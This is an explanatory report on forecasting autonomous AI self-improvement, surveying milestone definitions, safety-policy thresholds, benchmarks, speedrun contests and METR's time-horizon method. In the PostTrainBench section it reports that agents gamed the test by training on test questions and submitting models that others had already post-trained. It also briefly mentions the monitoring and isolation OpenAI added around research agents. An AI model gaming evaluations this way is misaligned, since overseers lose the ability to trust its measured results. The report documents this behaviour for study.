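# Forecasting when AI systems could autonomously improve their own architectures and training methods

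## Deciding which event to date

AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision) now do part of the research that AI companies use to improve their models. They write code, run experiments and report the results. Forecasters try to date the point at which such agents could find better model designs and training methods without human researchers directing them. The date matters to governments because capability gains could then arrive faster than institutions can absorb them, as Sarma, Steratore and colleagues warn in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), a paper from the policy institute RAND.

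In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

Good started from a machine that already surpassed people at everything. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI that then helps more with the next round, can begin well before AI reaches that level. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues point out that it could take many forms, and that one of them, AI producing or selecting better training data for the next model, is plausibly already under way. So a forecast needs to date a more specific event than "AI improves AI".

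### How research produces better models

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Its architecture is its parts and how they are connected. Most current language models use the transformer, an architecture that relates each fragment of a text to other fragments. A common refinement, the mixture of experts, divides part of the network into many blocks and sends each fragment through only a few of them, which reduces the processing needed. The training recipe is the set of choices about how to turn an architecture into a working model, including the data, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the values), the learning schedule and the amount of reinforcement learning (practice on tasks that yield a score). Compute is the processing used to train models, run them or test research ideas.

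To test a new learning schedule, a researcher might train two small models that differ only in the schedule and compare them. If the new schedule performs better, she repeats the comparison on larger models, because gains often shrink or vanish with size. If the gain holds, she uses the schedule in the next full training run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes a similar cycle at OpenAI, with building tests and finding bugs and safety problems as separate steps, and notes that trouble at any step can slow the whole cycle. OpenAI sorts its agents' work into six phases, using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends: choosing research directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings. Agent use grew across the cycle between January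 and August 2026, but agents still rarely did high-level planning.

How much that gap matters depends on what one thinks research involves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI advances mainly through unglamorous work, in which people take a system that works, scale up some part of it, see what breaks, engineer a fix and scale again. He considers the transformer and the mixture of experts rare exceptions. Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas but thinks it may not need to, since a system that can only do the routine work could still improve itself, more slowly. As evidence against AI creativity, he says he has seen no more impressive machine insight in the ten years since a DeepMind program startled Go players with its "Move 37".

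The product of all this work, once one sets aside bigger budgets and faster chips, is algorithmic progress: reaching the same performance with less compute. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier of 2012, has fallen about threefold a year, and that recent models show gains nearer sixfold. Many small changes account for most of it. They combine this with better hardware (about 1.5 times a year) and growing investment (about 2.5 times) into a growth rate for "effective compute":

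1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 times a year,

which they round down to 10. An agent that found better architectures and recipes would act on the last factor. If it doubled the pace, so that two years of algorithmic progress fitted into one, the 3 would become 9 and the product about 34.

Compute savings inside a company are hard to see from outside, so forecasters also track what the models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. Epoch estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, which allows comparison between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, and OpenAI also has one. More compute, better ideas from people and better ideas from AI all raise the score, so a rise alone does not identify the cause.

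### Four levels of automation

AI can enter the research cycle at four levels, and forecasts that sound alike often concern different ones.

1. Assistance: people decide what to try and do most of the work, while AI writes code or answers questions.
2. Execution: people specify an experiment and AI carries it out.
3. Self-direction: AI finds improvements repeatedly and chooses for itself what to try next.
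4. Succession: AI produces a complete successor, from the data and architecture to the finished model.

Sarma and colleagues found in October 2026 that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda (self-direction) or designs its own successors (succession). Execution was uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, reports that agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

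The phrase "recursive self-improvement" covers all four levels, so it is a poor choice of event to date. OpenAI's update defines it as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems", a definition that mere assistance satisfies. The company distinguishes this from "full" recursive self-improvement, which, according to Help Net Security, it says it does not know how to achieve safely. In *2027* (2026), the blogger therandomarchivist reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Brin meant that researchers and models were working together on the next models. Two people who agree on every fact could therefore give dates years apart for "the start of recursive self-improvement".

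### The milestones in use

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by what a company would be willing to give up. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the Automated Coder (AC) milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a lower bar than full automation. Suppose a leading AI company would produce software at half its present rate without its engineers and at a third without AI. It would keep the AI, so the milestone has been reached, even though the engineers still double the company's output.

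No company will make that trade, but OpenAI has asked its researchers about a milder one. The question was what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of team headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of team compute. AC would correspond to the company as a whole being willing to give up all of its software engineers.

The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) extends the comparison to research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly where a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Therandomarchivist instead summarises the requirement as complete automation of coding plus research judgement on a par with the best human's. AI might meet the first definition but not the second, because thousands of fast copies with ordinary research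 taste (skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing) might outproduce a small brilliant team. Beyond SAR, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues place Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast depends on which milestone is used, even when the same group forecasts both on the same day. In November 2026 the group's forecasters all thought SAR likely during 2027, but gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI only a 35–65% chance before 2028.

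Clark forecasts when "no-human-involved AI R&D" will arrive, meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. This is succession, but the definition leaves two points unclear. The first is whether the ability alone is enough. A company might have it for months without using it, so it is easier to date the point when a model has actually trained its successor from end to end. The second is whether a small model counts. Clark expects a proof of concept on a smaller model before anything at the frontier, where training costs far more and many people work on each model, so counting the smaller one gives an earlier date.

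OpenAI's two public targets are less demanding. By "research intern", OpenAI means a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company declared this goal reached in September 2026, based on its own measurements. Its definition sets no success rate, so a system could meet it whether it finishes three-day tasks sometimes or nearly always. According to OpenAI's November figures, agents working alone in October completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend). The supervisor might approve each project or read a monthly summary,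 and the system would be directing itself only in the second case.

Thomas Kwa replaces the threshold with a fraction, *f*, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. His model appears in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. Humans work only on the remaining tasks, which multiplies their effective labour by 1/(1 − *f*). Kwa estimates that *f* was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which gives a factor between 1.33 and 2. He designed the model never to reach 100% automation, so it dates 99% instead, where the factor is 100. That point would be hard to identify in practice. The factor is only 50 at 98%, so someone would have to count and weight research tasks accurately enough to tell 2% of human work from 1%.

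The companies' safety policies set thresholds for a different purpose, to trigger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, shown either by an agent that surpasses human research scientists or by a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also had two thresholds. One was full automation of the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The other was a dramatic acceleration of progress, defined as fitting two years of progress at the average 2018–2024 rate into one year. According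 to therandomarchivist, more recent planning language from Anthropic refers to systems that fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields including AI.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Who could observe it | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | The company's managers, by judgement | AI writes all the code, but a few engineers decide what to build |
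| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would choose the AI over the world's best human AI researchers working without AI | The company's managers and senior researchers | The AI wins on volume with weaker research taste |
| Clark's successor | A system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved | The company; outsiders if it publishes the record of the run | The successor is small, or no better than its maker |
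| OpenAI's research intern (declared September 2026) | AI does well-defined research tasks under human direction, some worth a few days of skilled work | OpenAI, from internal data | It finishes some multi-day tasks and fails most |
| OpenAI's automated researcher (target March 2028) | AI furthers deep learning and alignment research under human supervision | OpenAI | Supervisors still choose every direction |
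| 99% automation (Kwa) | AI can do 99% of AI research and development tasks | Anyone with an agreed, weighted list of tasks and access to the work | The last 1% is the choice of what to study |
| OpenAI's High threshold (2025 text) | Same effect as a capable mid-career engineer for every researcher | OpenAI, which reports it in system cards | Strong test scores, little change in researchers' output |
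| OpenAI's Critical threshold (2025 text) | An agent beyond human research scientists, or generational gains in a fifth of the 2024 time | OpenAI; outsiders can check the pace of releases | The pace rises because of extra compute or staff |
| Anthropic's entry-level threshold (2025 text) | AI fully automates an entry-level remote researcher's work | Anthropic | AI does the tasks but needs a senior colleague's frequent correction |
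| Anthropic's acceleration threshold (2025 text) | Two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate within one year | Anthropic, or an evaluator with access | Progress doubles, and AI accounts for only part of the gain |

The third column is the weakest part of nearly every row. Sarma and colleagues note that the leading companies do not systematically report the share of work they have automated, the compute they give to AI-directed experiments, or how far model improvements trace back to ideas that came from AI. Outsiders would need these figures. Access to a company can fill part of the gap, and METR obtained it for an assessment of research inside Anthropic that it published in November 2026. Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold is a disputed question of measurement.

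### How OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI applied one of these definitions to a product on sale. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for two new models, rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol as below High. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's determination that Astra is the first model at that level that it has deployed externally. An unreleased model could have reached that level sooner. Four months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had found that none of the three models it covered reached High.

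The rating draws on five tests in two stages. In the first stage, the model diagnoses failed OpenAI research experiments from their code and logs, and writes a small program that performs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version with the same output. In the second, it shortens the time to train a small language model from scratch to a set accuracy, improves an already trained model on a specified task within a fixed budget, and builds machine-learning models from competition data to be ranked against reference solutions. Therandomarchivist reports from the card that, on the small-model training task, Astra cut the baseline training time by 42.87% on average and Sol by 14.59%, in short experiments on a single type of chip. Thezvi observes that the two models score very close together on OpenAI's own version of the ECI, so a general capability index can evidently miss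 differences that matter for research.

In all five tests, the model is given the goal and the scoring method. It may discover a better training method, but it doesn't decide to work on training speed. The tests therefore provide evidence about execution but little evidence about self-direction. Even for the High threshold the evidence is indirect, because the 2025 wording of that threshold concerns the effect on every researcher's work, which a score on a contained task can only suggest. Thezvi thinks the tests are too thin to give a great picture alone but adequate when combined with experience of using the model internally, which seems fair. OpenAI acted on the rating anyway. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before widening internal use, OpenAI evaluated the model's behaviour, tightened the isolation of its research environments and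 built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

### An agent that tunes but never proposes

An agent somewhat better than Astra at this kind of work could reliably improve a training recipe it was given. It would adjust the data mixture, optimiser and schedule, test the changes at growing scale, and produce a recipe that uses a third less compute. It could do all this without ever having suggested a research direction that its users had not already set.

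An agent that is skilled at tuning but leaves the choice of research directions to people easily qualifies as OpenAI's research intern. It probably also meets the High threshold, if researchers across the company gain as much from it as from a good engineer. AC depends on software engineering in general, so skill at tuning isn't enough to show whether the agent meets it. Under Kwa's measure, the result depends on how research tasks are counted. If choosing directions makes up less than 1% of them, a company that uses such agents throughout could pass the 99% mark while people still make every important choice.

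SAR is harder to judge. The agent fails if SAR requires the judgement of the best human researcher. If SAR depends on which team a company would choose, the answer varies with the time period, which the definition doesn't specify. Over six months, a thousand tuning agents might beat the best human team working without AI, but over five years the human team might invent an architecture as important as the transformer while the agents were still refining the old one.

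The agent could fully meet Clark's standard if it can also handle the engineering of a full training run. If progress is mostly scaling and repair, a tuner like this agent can build a better successor, which can then do the same. Clark cites neural architecture search, in which a program tries out variations of a network's design, as an early precedent. But people set the range of designs those programs searched, and a critic of Clark's view would say the tuner is limited in the same way, because it will stop making gains once it exhausts the directions people gave it. The same disagreement arises within OpenAI's definition of its Critical threshold, since the agent fails the route that requires a superhuman scientist but might pass the one that measures speed.

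A forecast of autonomous improvement in architectures and training methods should date the arrival of self-direction. A usable test would be whether, over several successive models, most of the adopted changes that survived testing at scale began as ideas no person proposed, in areas no person chose. The tuner fails that test. A company could apply it using its own logs, and an evaluator with access could check the result. The published forecasts mostly date AC and SAR instead. Self-direction most likely falls between them, because AC requires no research taste and SAR requires a great deal, although agents might direct themselves in a narrow area of training research before they have taken over coding in general.

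## Testing whether AI agents can already find better architectures and training methods

AI agents can already improve how models are trained when people choose the target and supply a way to score the result. Most systems that do this repeatedly propose a change to some code, run it, score it and keep the best versions. To direct this work themselves, agents would also have to choose the target, and there is much less evidence that they can do that.

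### The search loop, step by step

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. A person sets it up with instructions, a working program to start from and an evaluator, which is a program that scores other programs. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out:

1. It picks earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
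2. Language models respond with modified versions of the code.
3. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
4. The best correct programs join the database, and the cycle starts again.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the process imitates natural selection, with the language model supplying mutations and the evaluator's scores determining which ones survive. AlphaEvolve also tries to keep a variety of programs, because a search that builds only on the best program so far can get stuck.

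Google used the loop on its own model training. Training consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, and a chip does each multiplication by splitting it into smaller ones. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the agent found a better way to split one of these multiplications in Gemini, Google's main language model. This made the kernel (the routine that performs the multiplication) 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result to roughly a third each year. Matching that would take about 110 separate gains of 1%. The saving in labour may matter more, since Google DeepMind says that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of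 expert effort.

AlphaEvolve has also redesigned a training procedure, although for a mathematical problem rather than a language model. To find faster ways of multiplying matrices, it changed the optimiser, the starting values and the measure of error in a program that learns by gradual adjustment. This took 15 successive mutations.

Simpler versions of the loop need little more than a coding agent and a script. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, had agents run 700 experiments in two days. Reports like this are hard to weigh because, as METR (2026) pointed out in July, such contributions are difficult to compare with human effort and people mostly report the successes. Tests that give many agents the same task avoid part of this problem.

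### Tests with a fixed score

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The rewritten program must still pass a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speed-up, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. The post does not report how long Claude took.

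Anthropic warns against reading 52x as a real-world training speed-up, because the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. The much newer GPT-6.2 Astra's 42.87% cut on OpenAI's small-model training task is a speed-up of only 1.75x. The trend on Anthropic's task is still informative, because the starting code stayed the same while the models changed. At this kind of work, Claude went from slightly below a skilled person's half-day result to far above it in eleven months.

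Comparisons of this kind go back to RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven automatically scored research-engineering problems, designed to compare agents with human experts under time limits. Its tasks now matter mainly because they are among those used to measure time horizons. Newer tests have agents carry out more of the training process.

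*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, but no starter code or data. The tasks combine four base models with seven benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice. The human baseline is the official version of each model, which its developer's experts post-trained with far more compute.

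In one of their runs, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a small Google model better at writing Python functions. It downloaded about 203,000 training examples and started a training run, which was only 38% finished after almost six hours and then timed out. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, fixed an error in the evaluation software and used the remaining time for a final round. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, and using Claude cost $4.62 in API fees.

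In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, against 7.5% for the untrained base models and 51.1% for the official versions. It had therefore closed

(23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) = 36%

of the gap. Even this flatters the agent. When Rank and colleagues simply showed the base models a few worked examples in the prompt, the average rose to 18.1%, so much of the gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format.

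Scores have risen since. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper from November, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score of one of the four base models from 4.52% to 36.48%, compared with 44.81% for the official version. By the same calculation, that closes 79% of the gap, although a result on one base model isn't strictly comparable with an average over four. The agent's version was better than the official one at function calling (producing correctly formatted requests to other software), scoring 93.5% against 84%, but much worse at creative writing, scoring 13.57% against 49.2%. The agent's task is also easier because it can optimise for one benchmark at a time, while a company's model has to be good at everything at once.

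PostTrainBench scores have to be checked for cheating. Rank and colleagues caught agents training on the test questions and submitting models that someone else had already post-trained. They used a language model to detect cheating and gave the offending agents the base model's score. Developers are also now trying to improve results on the benchmark. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raise scores by organising the agent's search for data or its planning. RSI-Dojo generates post-training tasks in bulk, so that developers can train a model to be good at post-training. Future gains on PostTrainBench will therefore partly reflect practice at this kind of test.

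### The NanoGPT speed record

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters (adjustable values), to a set level of prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Human progress in the contest is unusually well documented. METR (2026) classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Relatively routine changes accounted for about 21x of the 31x speed-up. People also found deeper ideas, including Muon, an optimiser that developers later used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

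AI agents shared credit with human contributors for four of the 77 records. METR judged none of the four to be deep, but noted that they looked much like recent human entries, and four cases are too few to show a difference. Nobody disclosed how many attempts had failed.

Agents have improved quickly at the contest. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), Zhao, Magka and colleagues gave agents the code behind one record and asked them to reproduce the next, which the agents struggled to do even with detailed hints. A year later, the AI company Prime Intellect let two agents, running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, work for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. In this version, contestants may change only the optimiser, the schedules, the starting values and some other settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt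 speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents got down to 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. They used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a stricter test that the company ran in August. It made 153 runs with 18 models, each on eight H200 chips for up to about nine days and without internet access. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the best human claim by then was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, and Claude Opus 5 came second with 54%. GPT-5.5 reached only 3,234. Its August run was much shorter than its May run, but the weaker result also suggests that its May result depended a good deal on ideas people had already published.

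Fable 5, the strongest agent, had closed 41% of the distance after 24 hours and twice that after 8.7 days. Most models had similar ideas, but the better models experimented more carefully. They repeated tests with borderline results, went back to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe, and removed changes that no longer helped. Fable 5 found some pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

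None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect says it can't tell whether this is due to the contest or to a limit of the models. The results are also noisy. Two runs of the same model ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, so large differences between models are more trustworthy than small ones. The company usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, so the headline figures show what an agent does on a good attempt.

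### Searching for new architectures

The contests mostly reward better training of a design that people supplied. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (July 2025) claims that a system called ASI-Arch could find new designs with no human involved. According to the paper, the system proposed architectures, trained them and used its analysis of the results to propose more. It ran 1,773 experiments and produced 105 designs that the paper describes as state of the art.

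The search covered one family of designs, called linear attention. A standard transformer compares each fragment of a text with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples that part of the work. Linear attention condenses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size, so the work only doubles. Researchers had already published many variations, which suits a program that recombines and adjusts existing designs. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports on a similar system that began with about 150 notes drawn from 100 papers. Its best design improved on a standard baseline by nearly three times as much as the best human design had, but that was a gain of only about one point, compared with 0.34.

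There are good reasons to doubt that such a gain would carry over to a large model. Training 1,773 candidates is practical only if each one is small, and a one-point lead at that size may disappear or reverse at the size companies use. With that many candidates, some will also score higher by luck. The ASI-Arch paper also leaves practical efficiency to future work, which is a serious gap because the purpose of these designs is to save computation.

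*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (October 2026) partly addresses this. Agents evaluated 63 candidates, and the researchers then trained the best one and existing designs at about 1.3 billion parameters, which is larger than anything in the search. The best candidate kept its advantage over the existing designs. The agents had also made a structural change to an existing design that stored its memory of the text in a matrix. They added a separate vector for information that is useful whatever the model is looking for. The vector learns first, and the matrix then corrects the remaining error.

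This is the best public evidence so far that agents can find an architectural improvement that carries over to larger models. The models were tiny by commercial standards, with less than a seventieth of the 100 billion parameters METR uses as its example of frontier scale. People also chose linear attention as the area for the agents to search.

### Why small experiments can mislead

Whether gains carry over depends on how an improvement interacts with size. Some improvements save the same fraction of compute in every model. Others save more as models grow. Suppose a model's error falls in proportion to C<sup>−a</sup> under an old method and C<sup>−b</sup> under a new one, where C is compute and b is larger than a. The new method then needs only C<sup>a/b</sup> to match the old one, so it saves a factor of

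C<sup>1 − a/b</sup>.

If a/b is 0.9, the saving is 2x at a thousand units of compute, 4x at a million and 16x at a trillion. An agent that tests only small models would measure only the 2x saving and might rank this method below a trick that saves 3x at small size and nothing at large size.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past efficiency gains from better algorithms came from changes that help more at larger scale. One was the move from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, to the transformer. Another was a better rule, known as Chinchilla, for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. Developers who kept building larger models gained efficiency by a factor in the tens of thousands, while algorithms for small models improved at closer to the pace of hardware.

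An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), came to a different conclusion. It tested whether the exponents themselves had changed over time and found the effect so small that its main model left it out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) agrees with the newer view and rejects the usual assumption that better algorithms multiply the value of compute equally at every scale. It also considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only to the extent that there is enough training compute to exploit them. A sudden leap in algorithms would then not have its full effect until more chips were available.

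If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the experiments that use the least compute are poor at revealing the kind of discovery that has mattered most. Human researchers have coped with the same problem. Muon, for example, began in the NanoGPT contest and now trains some very large models. But researchers had to test it at scale to learn whether it worked there, and an agent would have to do the same. Kernel work largely avoids this problem. AlphaEvolve sped up an operation that Gemini was already using, so Google could measure the benefit directly.

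### Open-ended research questions

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude agents a more open-ended task than any of these contests, which was to study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Anthropic acknowledges that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

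Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent without using a score, in what they call a shadow evaluation. They obtained two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave the agent the central question of each paper and asked the papers' authors to review its work. The agent could not look up the findings because they weren't on the web, and the authors could tell whether it had made progress because they had spent months on the same question.

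One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a tabular model's input data no longer resembles its training data. For each question, the agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of API credit, separate GPU credit and full web access. The authors rejected both of the agent's papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

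The agents were good at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The team also found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to its own.

The agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up too early when they ran into difficulty. On the personas question, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, it discarded six approaches in the first 14 hours and tried no others, though it had 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the approach could not work, which the reviewing author called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

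The agents could request reviews from a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response to the reviews, but they didn't start again with a better design. Both agents finished with more than half of their API credit unspent. A repeat of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, except that this agent used up its credit in just over two days.

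Two papers are too few to establish a success rate, since an agent that could answer a third of such questions well would still fail on both 44% of the time. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach, although the faults they listed were serious regardless. The study had no human control group working to the same six-day limit, and the original authors had taken much longer, so the result doesn't show that a person would have succeeded in that time. The agents also had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results.

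The models tested were also not the strongest available. Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test Anthropic's best model, Fable 5, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out months later. They also disclose that core members of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The pattern in the logs is the most convincing part of the study, and it recurred with a different model and different software. The study is good evidence of what these agents did wrong in mid-2026, but we can infer little from it about how long the weakness will last.

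It is also unclear how much this weakness matters. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than steady improvement against a known measure. If Clark is right that most progress comes from scaling up and fixing what breaks, agents that can't write papers good enough for NeurIPS could still do most of the development work.

### What is cheap to score and what is not

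The tests let a forecaster sort discoveries by how much computing it takes to find out whether an idea worked. Faster code with the same output takes the least, because a computer can check the output and time the run. Improvements to the recipe of a small model take little more. Prime Intellect's campaign in May used about 1.4 chip-hours per run, or a few dollars at the H100 rental prices that Rank and colleagues assume, so an agent can afford thousands of mistakes. On these problems the best agents now match or exceed what a skilled person does in hours or days, and a forecaster can treat this ability as already present. The August contest suggests that agents still fall somewhat short of what a community of people has found over many months.

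Evaluating architectures and training recipes for large models takes a lot of compute, because small experiments give only weak evidence and a confirming run may need as much compute as training a new model. Agents have produced promising candidates, one of which has held up at 1.3 billion parameters. A forecast shouldn't count such candidates as improvements to frontier models until someone has trained a frontier model with them. Outsiders will rarely see that happen, and the compute available for experiments limits how often it can.

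Choosing a research question, or recognising that a line of work will not succeed, is the hardest skill to score. The result may take months to appear, and the shadow evaluations needed experts who had spent months on the same problem. Anthropic has tried to measure a small part of this skill by taking 129 moments at which its researchers had gone off course and asking Claude for a better next step. A second Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

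Self-direction depends on this ability, which could arrive abruptly. If AI reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a score and train agents on open-ended questions much as they now train them on code. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations correctly rejected both papers, but they had no good paper to judge, so it is unknown whether they would have recognised one.

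## Measuring how long a task AI agents can complete

To track progress over several years, forecasters need a single scale for comparing old and new models. METR uses the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the agent itself usually works several times faster. Training steps saved and percentages of a gap closed don't allow this long-term comparison, because each applies to a single test and stops being informative once agents master it.

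### Collecting tasks and timing people

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They began with 170 tasks, all scored by computer. Of these, 66 are short tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take a person between one minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics chip. The remaining seven are the RE-Bench problems, which METR rates at eight hours each.

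METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They averaged about five years' experience and generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four hours counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no measured time.

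The agents then attempt the same tasks using a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task, and METR now uses six runs. Each run counts as a pass or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, the pass mark is based on human performance. On RE-Bench, it is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. METR also checks the runs for cheating, first with software and then with human reviewers.

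### Fitting the curve

Agents fail more often as tasks get longer. In the original data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that it fits to each agent separately:

p = σ(β × (log<sub>2</sub> h − log<sub>2</sub> t))

- p is the predicted probability that the agent completes a task.
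- t is the task's length in human time.
- h is the agent's 50% horizon.
- β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls each time the task length doubles.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The values of t come from the human timings, and h and β are fitted to the agent's passes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the 50% horizon. Tasks in large families of similar tasks get less weight, so that a dozen versions of one problem don't dominate the result.

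METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks show how to use the formula. METR put its 50% horizon at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. For a success rate of 80%, the number inside σ has to be ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386. The gap between the two horizons is

log<sub>2</sub>(289/27) = 3.42 doublings,

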